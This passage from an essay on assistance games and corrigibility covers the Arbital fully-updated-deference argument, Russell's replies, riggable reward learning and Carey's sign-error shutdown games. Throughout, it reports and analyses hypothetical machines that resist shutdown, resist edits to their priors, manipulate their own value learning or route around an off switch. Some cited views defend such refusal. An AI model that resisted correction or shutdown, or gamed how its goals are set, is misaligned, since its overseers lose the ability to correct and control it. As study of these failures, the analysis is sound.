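The fixed objective is the average of the candidate reward functions, which supports Russell's concession that uncertainty alone changes very little. Ramachandran and Amir prove the equivalent result for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. In that setting, a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in different states, and the weights depend only on the policy and on how the world works. The policy's average value over the candidate reward functions therefore equals its value under the average reward function, so a policy that is best for the average reward function is also best for the uncertain machine.

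Suppose Alice is on a flight and cannot answer. The robot books the hotel, just as it would have if someone had told it the booking was worth exactly 10. It would also have booked the hotel if its range had been −400 to 420 instead of −40 to 60.

The option that is best on average may also be one that no possible owner would choose. In the version of the office-supply game where θ is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, a robot that cannot watch the human does best by making the mixed batch, worth 50 under either value. But an owner with θ = 0.8 would rather have 90 paperclips, and an owner with θ = 0.2 would rather have 90 staples, worth 72 to the owner in each case.

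Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew this result and studied off switches because of it, since a person reaching for the switch is the kind of observation that the averaging argument rules out. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an Arbital critique from the circle of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies the averaging argument to a machine that has learned from people but has run out of useful evidence. Its remaining uncertainty then has no effect on what it does, as with the hotel robot.

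### Why the machine would protect its prior

When a designer finds that the hotel robot distrusts Alice too much, the obvious remedy is to edit its human model. After the edit, the robot would ask Alice and obey her. Using its current human model, the robot values that policy at 7.6, whereas it values booking regardless, as it will do without the edit, at 10. It therefore calculates that the edit would lose 2.4, when the edit would in fact raise the value to Alice from 10 to 18.

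The same reasoning works for any prior and any human model. Let q* be the policy that maximises expected W, and let q′ be the policy the machine would follow after the edit. Then V(q′) cannot exceed V(q*). At best the edit makes no difference, and usually it looks like a loss, so the machine has the same reason to resist it that the coffee robot had to disable its switch.

An uncertain machine may take an attempt to edit it as a sign that something is wrong. But the attempt is part of the history, like any other observation, and the existing prior and human model determine what the machine concludes from it. The hotel robot might conclude that Alice dislikes this hotel. It cannot conclude that she is more reliable than its human model allows, because its prior does not include that possibility. A designer could add the possibility by including a prior over how reliable people are, but would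 then have a larger prior to get right.

Arbital makes this point about the "meta-utility function", its term for the rule that turns evidence into a utility function. By default, the machine resists changes to this rule as it would resist changes to an ordinary utility function. But the hotel robot would give way if resisting lost it more than 2.4, and it would favour an edit that only made it calculate faster. The argument applies only to machines that maximise W and can foresee what an edit would do, so it does not show that every AI system now in use reasons this way.

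### Why designers want a closed rule

A good reason to settle the learning rule in advance is that a machine that could influence the rule might do so for its own convenience. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observes that learning values differs from learning facts because the machine already has some values when it starts. Those values can make it less willing to learn new ones, or more inclined to manipulate the learning process.

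Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the danger with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. If the answer is "banker", the child's reward function becomes the banker's, which is easy to satisfy and yields a reward of 10. If the answer is "doctor", it becomes the doctor's, which yields a reward of 1. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then asks the mother, and so chooses a reward function without learning anything. The child would still ask her if doing so carried a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, even though asking the father would then score higher under either function taken alone.

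"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" calls a learning process riggable if the agent's own actions change which reward function it can expect to end up with. In the paper's experiment, an agent was trained on a small grid where it could collect money, representing a career in banking, or a stethoscope, representing a career in medicine. It could also ask either parent which career to choose. Each turn reduced its reward by 0.1, and it gave the two careers equal weight until it asked. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to go straight for the money without asking. It valued this choice at 4.9 because it still gave the careers equal weight, but the choice was worth −0.1 under the reward function the parents' answer would have given it.

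A properly built assistance game does not have this defect. The human's preferences are fixed before the game starts, so the robot's questions can reveal them but cannot change them. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. The robot therefore cannot raise the average value of the booking by choosing what to ask. In the first hotel table, that average is 10 whether or not the robot asks.

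Keeping the average probability of each goal constant does not by itself stop an agent from manipulating its goals. In one example, a coin flip decides which colour a chess-playing agent plays and which colour it should want to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent swaps them because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

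Their envelope example shows what a designer gives up to get uninfluenceable learning. A machine told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can only try to find out what the envelope contains. People might prefer to tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, since they could still change their minds, but then the machine could write the contents itself. A third option is to have it maximise what people would have written if they had never switched it on. This is safe from tampering, but the designer has to define that hypothetical case exactly.

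Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must do much of the work rigorously in advance. This unexpectedly supports the first premise, because a designer who closes the learning rule to changes to stop the machine from manipulating it also gives up an easy way to correct it.

### Spizzirri on closure

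In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) centres a broader critique of AI alignment on this closing of the rule. Spizzirri argues that every institution and every mind has specifications, and that these are harmless until closure, when the process a specification governs stops updating it.

Spizzirri distinguishes four kinds of closure. Parameter closure means that the system's weights no longer change after training. Oversight closure means that people have stopped seriously monitoring and correcting it. Objective closure means that what it optimises does not change in response to its own operation, and conceptual closure means that it cannot revise the concepts through which it interprets values. A system with both objective and conceptual closure is caught in the trap, even if its weights keep changing. Spizzirri argues that Russell's framework "reduces closure but does not eliminate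 it", because the machine's deference to correction addresses oversight closure but leaves objective closure in place.

Spizzirri presents these categories as testable, but the result of the objective closure test for the hotel robot depends on what counts as its objective. If the objective is the value the robot currently expects from the booking, it changes during operation, from 10 to 30 or −20, but if the objective is W, it stays the same. Spizzirri's verdict therefore depends on taking W as the objective. That choice is reasonable for judging what the machine would protect, but less so for judging whether it responds to people.

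Conceptual closure is harder for a defender to answer. In one of Spizzirri's examples, designers might train an assistant to get explicit approval before it does anything important. Over time, users come to trust it and approve things they would have refused from a stranger. Their approval is then no longer a reliable sign of free consent, which nobody anticipated when writing the rule. In the hotel table, a yes from Alice is worth 30 whether she thought about the booking or has got used to saying yes. The history may record the difference, but the human model doesn't take it into account.

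Spizzirri argues that frequent updates do not solve this if they supply new data within the old framework. The alternative is an "open" specification, in which continuing interaction with people can change the system's concepts as well as its estimates. Spizzirri admits that an open system might drift away from human values or be manipulated, and that the arrangements for monitoring it could themselves become closed. The results of Armstrong and colleagues strengthen the worry about manipulation, because if people can keep changing a rule, the machine may be able to influence it too. Spizzirri describes what an open system should be able to do, but leaves its design to later papers.

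### Whether people have utility functions

A more basic objection is that there may be no true θ to find. Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function puts every outcome on one scale, so if Berlin is right, no utility function completely represents a person's values. Every θ in an assistance game's prior is a utility function, so the machine can be uncertain about which one a person has but not about whether she has one.

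Scott Alexander reached a similar view by a less philosophical route in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.) He had spent the day writing and deleting drafts while frowning at his keyboard, and asked whether that was his revealed preference. People also want things without wanting their consequences, and change their minds when someone describes the same option differently. Whoever programs the machine has to decide how to interpret all this, and some interpretations would be terrible. Alexander objects that the proposal was meant to spare people from having to write down their preferences correctly at the first attempt, but someone must still get the rules for inferring those preferences right at the first attempt.

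In terms of the four premises, if there were no true θ, W would depart from what people want even if the designer had chosen the prior with great care. That would not settle how large the departure is. A utility function might be a poor theory of a person and still be a good enough guide to which hotel she would like.

### What a reply has to deny

A reply to the objection has to reject at least one premise. Rejecting the first requires a machine whose designer does not fix a prior or a human model. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues partly achieve this. They judge the assistant in a repeated game by its regret, which measures how far the human and assistant fall short over the whole sequence of preferences. Their guarantee therefore does not depend on averaging over a designer's prior. But the designer still chooses the set of possible preferences and the source of the reward signal, and if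 the signal is wrong, the assistant will learn to pursue the wrong objective. Adding a prior over priors does not avoid the premise either, unless the series of priors ends somewhere harmless.

The second premise assumes that each θ assigns a single number to a history. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) identifies this as an assumption of completeness, meaning that a person can always rank two options or call them equally good. Without completeness, the machine would have several valuations of each history and no single W. Spizzirri replies to such proposals that the machine still has to act. If two plans are each better in some respect, it must weight those respects, pick arbitrarily or ask a person to decide. Weights would bring back a single W, and asking a person every time would be impractical.

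If Russell's side rejects the third premise, and the machine does not maximise expected reward, it might never try to protect its prior, but the off-switch theorem would no longer apply to it. Similarly, Alexander reports a complaint from Yudkowsky's side that nobody knows how to make a deep learning system play an assistance game at all. If that were right, the danger of a machine maximising the wrong W would disappear, but so would the benefits of one maximising the right W. Russell replied that the complaint is true only of systems based purely on deep learning, and that future designs may combine deep learning with more programmable methods.

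In his replies, Russell mostly leaves the first three premises unchallenged and disputes the fourth. He compares the move up a level to writing a square-root algorithm instead of guessing the root of a huge number, and he argues that the machine could become certain of something terrible only if its prior had excluded the truth. Alexander thought the dispute depended on whether a machine could arrive at a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. Yudkowsky answered that it could, without ever becoming certain, if it reached the point where further evidence was no longer worth collecting while its average estimate was still far from what people want.

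## What the agent does when it has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot waits for the human's answer because it can learn from that answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that this result is limited because the switch is the game's only source of information about preferences. A robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself whether to act.

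A machine is fully updated when it expects no further evidence about preferences to be worth the time and resources needed to collect it. It may still be uncertain. However long it observes people, it cannot expect to learn more about θ than it was uncertain of at the start. For example, a million equally likely candidates for θ amount to about 20 bits of uncertainty, which 20 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would resolve. Because the total is limited, the expected gain from each new observation eventually shrinks towards zero. If observations always take some time or resources, the machine will at some point stop collecting evidence. The Arbital article on fully updated deference asks why such a machine would still let people shut it down.

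### Three candidates and five policies

In the article's example, a machine gives each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, a one-third probability of being the true one. No outcome is close to the best for all three. The machine also believes that people's behaviour follows the true function. If U₂ is true, people left to themselves will pursue something similar to it and reach an outcome that is fairly good according to U₂, and the same goes for the other two.

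Suppose the machine comes to favour U₁ and starts to optimise mostly for that. It then sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. They would not do this if U₁ were true, so the machine rules out U₁ and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each. It has five policies to choose from:

- carry on optimising U₁
- switch to U₂
- switch to U₃
- hedge, by optimising the average of U₂ and U₃
- shut down and let people pursue whatever they value.

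Let m be the outcome the machine would reach by hedging, and let v₂ and v₃ be the outcomes people would reach if U₂ or U₃ were true. The machine prefers shutdown to hedging when

½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

Hedging is by definition the best policy the machine can follow alone, given its present beliefs, so if shutdown is better than hedging, it is also better than the other three policies.

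Suppose the machine could achieve at most 100 under the true function, and that optimising a wrong function is worth −40.

| Policy | If U₂ is true | If U₃ is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with U₁ | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Switch to U₂ | 100 | −40 | 30 |
| Switch to U₃ | −40 | 100 | 30 |
| Hedge | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Shut down | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Shutdown is the better choice even though the machine expects people to achieve much less than it could with full knowledge, because people would at least be pursuing the right goal.

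This depends on there being many dissimilar candidate goals. If people could only want paperclips or staples, a universe filled half with each would probably score better on average than anything people would plausibly do. Hedging gets worse as the number of goals increases, because the machine has to divide its effort among them. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that with two candidates left, shutdown is the better choice only if people would do about half as well as the machine would if it knew the truth, while with a million, a tiny fraction is enough. A realistic prior covers a very wide range of preferences, so it seems to make shutdown an easy choice.

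### The sixth policy

None of these five policies lets the machine gather more evidence before it acts, so Arbital adds a sixth, which is to avoid shutdown, learn as much as possible about the true function, and then optimise the result. If learning identifies the true function but takes time and effort that reduce the payoff by 5, this policy is worth 95 whether U₂ or U₃ is true. Shutdown is worth 60, so the machine stays on.

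The wide range of candidate functions no longer favours shutdown. It did so only by making hedging a poor option, and a machine that learns first does not need to hedge. The learning does not have to be perfectly reliable, either. If p is the probability that the machine ends up with the right function, the sixth policy is worth 100p − 40(1 − p) − 5, which is more than the 60 from shutdown when p is above 75 per cent. With perfectly reliable learning, shutdown would win only if learning reduced the payoff by more than 40, or if people could do almost as well as the informed machine, which becomes less likely as the machine becomes more capable.

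Alexander illustrates the policy with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. When its programmers try to shut it down, they argue that people left in charge would at least get the colour right. The machine asks them what the colour is, they tell it red, and it goes ahead with red paperclips. Its objective is terrible because its prior left out nearly everything people want. Its uncertainty about the colour didn't protect anyone, because it needed only one answer from them.

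### Why later knowledge matters now

Arbital argues that a machine able to foresee its own learning has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has finished learning.

A Bayesian machine cannot predict which way its beliefs will move, because if it expected to favour U₂ tomorrow, it would already have reason to favour U₂ today. In the example, its future probability for U₂ must average one half. But it can predict that it will be better informed, and that either answer will lead to an outcome worth 95. This is enough for it to reject shutdown now, while it still considers both functions equally likely. The robot in Freedman and Gleave's 100-round game ignored an order to shut down for the same reason.

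The article also gives a general version of the argument. Let T be the utility function the machine would have after collecting all the evidence it reasonably could and averaging over any remaining uncertainty. If its programmers can predict that it will eventually prefer to run things without them, a sufficiently capable machine can predict this too, and will act on that prediction. The article concludes that such a machine would be as corrigible or incorrigible as one that had T as its objective from the start. Even a machine that reasoned about as well as a person, or perhaps less well, might predict what its learning would lead to.

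This conclusion is right about shutdown, but the two machines would differ in other ways. A machine that knew T would start optimising it at once, while one uncertain about T has reason to ask questions, avoid irreversible actions and preserve the people it is learning from. These habits would give people more time to notice a problem, though the machine would still resist shutdown.

### Making preferences unlearnable

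The Arbital article shows that a designer would face a dilemma if they tried to remove the sixth policy by choosing a prior under which the machine could never find out whether U₂ or U₃ was true.

Shutdown is attractive to the machine only if it believes that people would bring about v₂ if U₂ were true and v₃ if U₃ were true. People would then behave differently in the two cases, so the machine can learn which case it is in by watching them.

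Suppose instead that people would behave the same way whether U₂ or U₃ was the true function, and so reach the same outcome, worth 60 under either. The machine could aim for that outcome itself, so hedging would be worth at least 60 rather than 40, and shutdown would lose its advantage. A capable machine could probably find an outcome that was even better under both functions. If the true function were unrelated to what people did, the machine would have no reason to defer to them and would treat the average of U₂ and U₃ as its objective.

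The dilemma assumes that the machine can stay in control and still observe the behaviour it would learn from. This may not always be true, because people may discover some of their preferences only by living with their own choices for years, and a machine that made those choices for them would never see the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another possible reason for keeping an off switch. Even if a robot knew the human's utility function exactly, the human might know a crucial fact about the world that the robot did not. Both reasons concern information, so they last only while the machine has no easier way to get it, and it could often get a missing fact by asking the human.

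Arbital suggests looking for a machine that expects its own learning to fail. If people tried to shut it down, it would conclude that even its fully updated beliefs would serve the true function worse than people left to themselves, which is roughly what the programmers think when they try to shut it down. But an ordinary Bayesian machine would update on their attempt, as it would on an attempt to edit it, and then trust the result.

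The article compares this with Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever you choose will be wrong. The machine would similarly have to believe that any conclusion it reached about its goal would be wrong, even after allowing for this belief, and that shutting down was the only exception. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the puzzle, but the article does not use them to design a machine.

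### Russell's reply

Russell answered the argument in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published in 2022. He said that as long as the machine can still learn something, it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky replied that the machine can see in advance when its learning will end, and will protect itself now so that it can act then.

Russell also argued that the off-switch theorem already covers the sixth policy, with "do nothing, keep observing" as the machine's proposed action. People might have good reasons to object, since the machine could be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the machine is certain what they will decide, it should therefore tell them its plan and leave the switch working. Russell saw no problem with a machine that kept observing when this was "absolutely guaranteed to be harmless".

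This reply works if the machine assigns some probability to staying on being harmful. If U₂ or U₃ is true, staying on to learn gains 35 over shutting down. If there is also a small probability q that staying on would be 100 worse than shutting down, asking the human avoids an expected loss of 100q, because a rational human would press the button only in the harmful case. When asking has no downside, any q above zero gives the machine a reason to ask. In Arbital's example with these numbers, q is zero, because U₂ and U₃ both favour the sixth policy. If the programmers still press the button, the machine can only interpret this as a mistake.

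A small q may not be enough if people make mistakes. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time in either case. By the comparison of harms and benefits in Wängberg and colleagues' analysis, asking is worthwhile only if

q × 0.95 × 100 > (1 − q) × 0.05 × 35

so q has to be above about 1.8 per cent. A machine that put the chance of harm at 1 per cent would raise it to about 16 per cent on receiving an order to shut down, and would still calculate that staying on was better. Russell's reply therefore needs the machine to take seriously the possibility that its own continued operation is harmful, and to trust people to recognise when it is.

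Another difficulty is that observation is only the start of the sixth policy. A machine might watch people harmlessly for a year and then do something they would want to stop. It could ask them again before acting, but by then it would have less reason to, because it would have less left to learn from their answer.

A fully updated machine can still revise its beliefs. Even if it put the odds against shutdown being right at a billion to one, about 30 independent observations that each doubled the odds in favour would bring the odds to about even. People who objected strongly and persistently, and who plainly understood the situation, might provide that much evidence, but only if the machine's prior gave some probability to their being right and its model of humans treated their objections as informative.

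Yudkowsky did not think such safeguards would be enough. He granted that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, and that looking for one is progress towards what he calls a sovereign. Alexander explains the term as an AI so good that nobody would ever want to stop or redirect it. But Yudkowsky argued that this brings designers no closer to a machine they can shut down, because if they left out one line of the rule, the machine would not let them add it.

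### When refusing shutdown may be correct

Ivan Vendrov, who has defended preference uncertainty against the Arbital argument, asks whether the machine in the example is right to think that shutdown would be bad for people. He notes that the true human utility function is not among the three candidates in the original version. Supporters of preference uncertainty would already regard this as a serious design error. Vendrov therefore reconsiders the example, assuming that one of the three is correct.

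The machine still refuses to shut down, because it expects to do better than people under each candidate objective. If it is right, its refusal gives people 95 instead of 60, measured by their own preferences. It could be wrong, but Vendrov expects more capable machines to make fewer such mistakes. He concludes that the example combines two other problems, a misspecified prior and competitive pressure that may lead developers to select machines more for effective action than for accurate beliefs.

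One objection to Vendrov is that the prior and the human model partly determine what counts as a mistake. A more capable machine will better predict what people do, but it may still misjudge what they want if its human model is wrong. His argument therefore needs a correct human model as well as a prior that includes the truth.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thinks people may want an assistant that refuses some orders. A toddler in a rage might wish its parents dead, but granting the wish would clearly be bad for the toddler. Shah also doubts that a very capable assistant would stop learning too early. If it had a billion years in which to act, it could spend a thousand of them, a millionth of the total, learning a single bit of information about human preferences. This would be worthwhile if the information had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything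 the assistant did afterwards.

Shah's calculation answers the worry that the machine will settle for a careless guess well. It does not help if the machine misinterprets the evidence, since it could then spend a thousand years becoming more confident in a mistake. Shah accepts that nobody knows how to specify the prior and the human model correctly, and that a machine people cannot switch off leaves a smaller margin for error.

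Vendrov and Shah argue that a well-specified machine would benefit people, while Yudkowsky argues that such a machine would not be corrigible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that neither property implies the other, so a machine could accept every correction and still leave people worse off, or resist correction and leave them better off.

### Christiano's diagnosis

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains why critics still care about the argument from fully updated deference. Preference uncertainty does not make a machine corrigible once it has used all the evidence, so designers still need a learning procedure that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers think such a procedure would be very hard to find. They became interested in corrigibility because they hoped that a machine people could correct would let them do without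 one, but preference uncertainty does not provide such a machine.

Christiano also explains why Vendrov's reply does not satisfy these researchers. They mostly expect the prior to be wrong or the available data not to determine human values, so they are unwilling to set misspecification aside. Christiano allows that preference uncertainty could still be useful if the limit is far off, in which case imperfect value learning might serve as a stopgap.

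If an agent is to keep deferring after it has nothing left to learn, its deference needs a basis other than uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) models human override as a cost that does not depend on the machine's goal. It conjectures that AI systems in practice usually have settled goals rather than uncertain ones, but it acknowledges rival views, including Christiano's suggestion that training could make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance.

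### If the prior and the human model are correct

If the prior and the human model are correct, the argument no longer shows that resisting shutdown is harmful. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) cites a result that a machine with the correct posterior never lowers expected reward by departing from the human's recommendation. In the example, the sixth policy really would be worth 95 to people on average.

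People might also want the final say for its own sake. A correct prior would allow for this, and if they valued it at more than 35, shutdown would become the best policy. A fully updated machine would then comply even with no uncertainty left, because it would know that people wanted control.

People still cannot tell from the machine's refusal whether its prior and human model are correct. A machine could calculate 95 for staying on and 60 for shutting down whether it had learned their preferences or something else. Suppose the programmers think the machine is probably right, but that if it is wrong, leaving it on will be worth −1,000. Always using a working switch would leave them 35 worse off if the machine were right and 1,060 better off if it were wrong. They should want the switch if they put the chance of error above about 3 per cent.

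The programmers are unsure whether they gave the machine the right prior and human model, but this gives the machine no reason to let them use the off switch. Its calculation accounts for its own uncertainty about people's preferences but not for the programmers' doubt. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* points out that if the prior is wrong, the posterior does not converge on the truth, and overriding people can make them worse off.

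## Wrong priors over human preferences

Russell argued that a machine could become certain of something terrible only if its prior had excluded the truth. A designer can exclude the truth by accident, for instance by leaving out something people care about or getting a sign wrong. The machine may then never find out what people want, however long it learns from them.

### Learning when the truth has no probability

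Because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

Suppose a person chooses between X and Y many times and picks X half the time. The machine considers two hypotheses and gives them equal probability at the start. According to A she picks X 60 per cent of the time, and according to B 90 per cent. After 100 choices, 50 of them X, the odds of A against B are

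(0.6⁵⁰ × 0.4⁵⁰) / (0.9⁵⁰ × 0.1⁵⁰) = (0.24 / 0.09)⁵⁰ ≈ e⁴⁹

or about 2 × 10²¹ to 1. The machine is practically certain of A, although A is false.

Statisticians measure the distance between the truth and a hypothesis by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If she really picks X with probability p and the hypothesis gives it probability q, the divergence is

D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

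This is about 0.02 for A and 0.51 for B. Each choice therefore adds an average of 0.49 to the logarithm of the odds for A, and 100 choices add 49. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved the general result that when the prior excludes the truth, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses in the prior with the smallest divergence from the truth. Their result covers priors over infinitely many hypotheses, so a large set of hypotheses does not by itself prevent the posterior from concentrating near wrong ones.

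There may also be more than one closest hypothesis, as *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) notes in tracing this line of work to a 1966 paper by Berk. If the machine's two hypotheses were 40 and 60 per cent, both would be equally far from the truth. If X happened to be chosen 55 times in 100, the odds would still be 58 to 1 in favour of 60 per cent, and later choices could move them just as far towards 40 per cent.

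Evidence can overcome a very small prior probability, but not a prior of zero. If the machine had given the true figure of 50 per cent a prior of one in a million, that figure would typically have become more probable than A after about 640 choices. Designers should therefore give every possible hypothesis a prior above zero, but they can do so only for hypotheses that the machine can represent.

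The closest hypothesis, the one that best predicts the data, may be a poor guide to what the person values. Suppose Alice always books hotels near the hospital where she has treatment, and in her region these happen to be the cheap ones. A robot whose hypotheses cover only price and comfort will conclude that she wants cheap rooms, and will predict her bookings well. In a city where the cheap rooms are far from the hospital, it will confidently book the wrong room. Spizzirri raises a similar problem for machines that change their environment, because a reward function inferred from behaviour in the old environment may not apply in the new one.

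The machine's own actions can also affect which false hypothesis fits best. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models a machine that can either answer honestly or agree with the user, and learns whether the user liked the answer. Suppose people like honest answers 80 per cent of the time and agreeable ones 70 per cent. All the machine's hypotheses assume that these two figures add to 100, so it cannot represent people who like both. If it starts by agreeing, it observes 70 per cent approval, infers that honesty would get 30, and keeps agreeing. If it starts by being honest, it infers that agreeing would get 20 per cent, and stays honest.

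With a correct model, the machine would settle on honesty whenever people liked it more than agreement. With this model, it is certain to do so only if people like honesty over half the time and agreement under half the time. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models matched their predictions. This support is indirect because language models do not explicitly update a list of hypotheses by Bayes' rule.

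### A sign error and a shutdown button

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey uses a series of small games to show how such errors affect shutdown. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and recommends an action. The machine knows these odds and learns from her recommendation, but makes its own choice. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the machine's reward function adds 52θ instead of subtracting it. The machine does not account for this possibility.

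| | Risky action, θ = 0 | Risky action, θ = 1 | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | −50 | 1 |
| Reward with the sign error | 2 | 54 | 1 |

A faulty machine calculates that the risky action is better under both values of θ, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends, and would do so even if it knew θ exactly. With probability 5 per cent, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. The payoff is then −50, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. No outcome has a payoff above 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does. The highest expected value the human can achieve is −1.05.

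These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. With the same rewards, the game would have a positive value if the chance of a sign error were below about 6 per cent. Even then, a faulty machine would ignore the human.

Carey next adds a shutdown button, which the human can use after the machine has begun the risky action but before the harm occurs. This changes nothing if the machine decides for itself whether to obey, because a faulty machine calculates an expected value of 54 for carrying on. If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey the button, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the machine down if it ignores the recommendation. The outcome is then worth 1 with a working machine and 0 with a faulty one, so the game's expected value is 0.9.

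The hard-coded button fails if the machine can avoid it. In the next game, the machine can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where the human can press the button. The faulty machine takes this route because the human might otherwise shut it down, and the game's value is negative again.

Carey tries two remedies. A large reward for shutting down makes both the faulty machine and a working one stop, so the game is worth 0. The other remedy, utility indifference, makes the reward for shutting down exactly equal to what the machine would have expected from carrying on. This restores the value of 0.9 if bypassing the button carries a small penalty. If bypassing it brings a small gain, perhaps because the machine can use the button's parts for something else, the faulty machine bypasses it and the value is negative. Carey also considers keeping the machine always exactly indifferent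 and letting the human break ties. The machine would then defer to her in everything, so there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

The theorems on deference do not apply here because they assume that the machine has the correct posterior. Carey argues that to meet this assumption, a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning on that scale is intractable. Designers will use approximations instead, any of which may contain a mistake. People want a shutdown button for cases where something else has gone wrong, such as this.

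Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module with code that engineers could verify, and which would work even if the prior and the reward function were wrong. The rest of the system would need to have a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the research, presents such modules in its announcement, *New paper*, as an extra line of defence for systems that learn their utility function. Carey thinks assistance games could describe such a system, but does not build one.

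In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a target for such designs called shutdown instructability. The machine must always shut down when told to, the human must ask for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse for her, and shutting down must never leave her worse off than a neutral baseline. They prove that any machine meeting these conditions has an expected value to the human of at least zero. This guarantee depends on how the machine and the human behave, so the machine's prior doesn't have to be correct. But someone has to supervise the machine constantly, and designers still have to find a way to make a machine behave like this.

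### Missing and superfluous features

Designers might more easily overlook a feature, meaning some aspect of the world that people care about, than make a mistake as drastic as a sign error. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this case in simulations in *Should Robots be Obedient?* A human who sometimes makes mistakes gives a robot a series of orders. The robot infers her preferences from the orders and may disobey if it calculates that another action would suit her better. With a correct model, it can do better than a robot that follows every order, because it learns to disregard her mistakes.

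In the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, and the human cared about ten features of each. When the robot's model left out some of these features, the robot had no way to give them weight, so it obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. When the model contained extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often and still did better than the obedient robot, because it could learn to ignore them.

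A missing feature can lead a system to disobey. Suppose a heating system can set a room to 18, 21 or 24 degrees, and each of its hypotheses gives the temperature a fixed positive or negative weight. The best setting is then 24 if the weight is positive and 18 if it is negative, but never 21, so the system treats every order for 21 degrees as a mistake. If its hypotheses also included the distance from 21 degrees, it could explain the order. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

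They also devised a test for missing features. It uses a robot that acts on the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the θ that makes the human's orders most probable, leaving the prior aside. If at least one θ makes her first order the best action, this robot will follow that order. The test has three steps:

- For an initial period the robot obeys every order.
- It takes each of these orders on its own, calculates the maximum likelihood estimate from that order alone, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action.
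- If it would have done so almost every time, it starts to act on its own estimates. If not, it probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying.

With an initial period of ten orders, the test improved the robot's performance when features were missing and did no harm when none were. However, the test relies on a property of the maximum likelihood estimate. Milli and colleagues did not know of a similar test for the optimal Bayesian robot, which the theorems on deference describe.

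Carey found another gap. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, and the robot always performs the bad one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

### Looking for gaps in the prior

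A robot that tracks its uncertainty normally infers which of its hypotheses is right, on the assumption that one of them is. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tried to have the robot detect when this assumption fails. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm downwards because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses include the distance to the table. The robot estimates the rationality parameter β together with θ. If her push is unlikely under every θ, the estimate of β falls, and the robot treats this as a sign that its hypotheses don't capture what she wants. It then learns less from the push than it would if it assumed she was reliable.

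A low β could equally mean the person is careless, and in the off-switch game a robot has less reason to wait for a careless human. The designer therefore has to make sure that low confidence leads the robot to stop and ask rather than overrule her.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on motion-planning tasks with few features. They warn that a robot can still mistake a gap in its hypotheses for human error, particularly if it has many hypotheses, because one of them will probably fit any single push fairly well. This complicates the advice to include extra features. Extra features make the model less likely to omit something, but the robot may need much more human input to notice any omission that remains.

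Much recent work addresses an easier problem, in which the feature is on the robot's list but people have not shown the robot how to handle it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot learning to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. If the cup's distance from the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the person may not care about the distance, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot looks for features that vary in this way, tells her which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In simulations, it recovered the true reward faster than when it asked about features at random.

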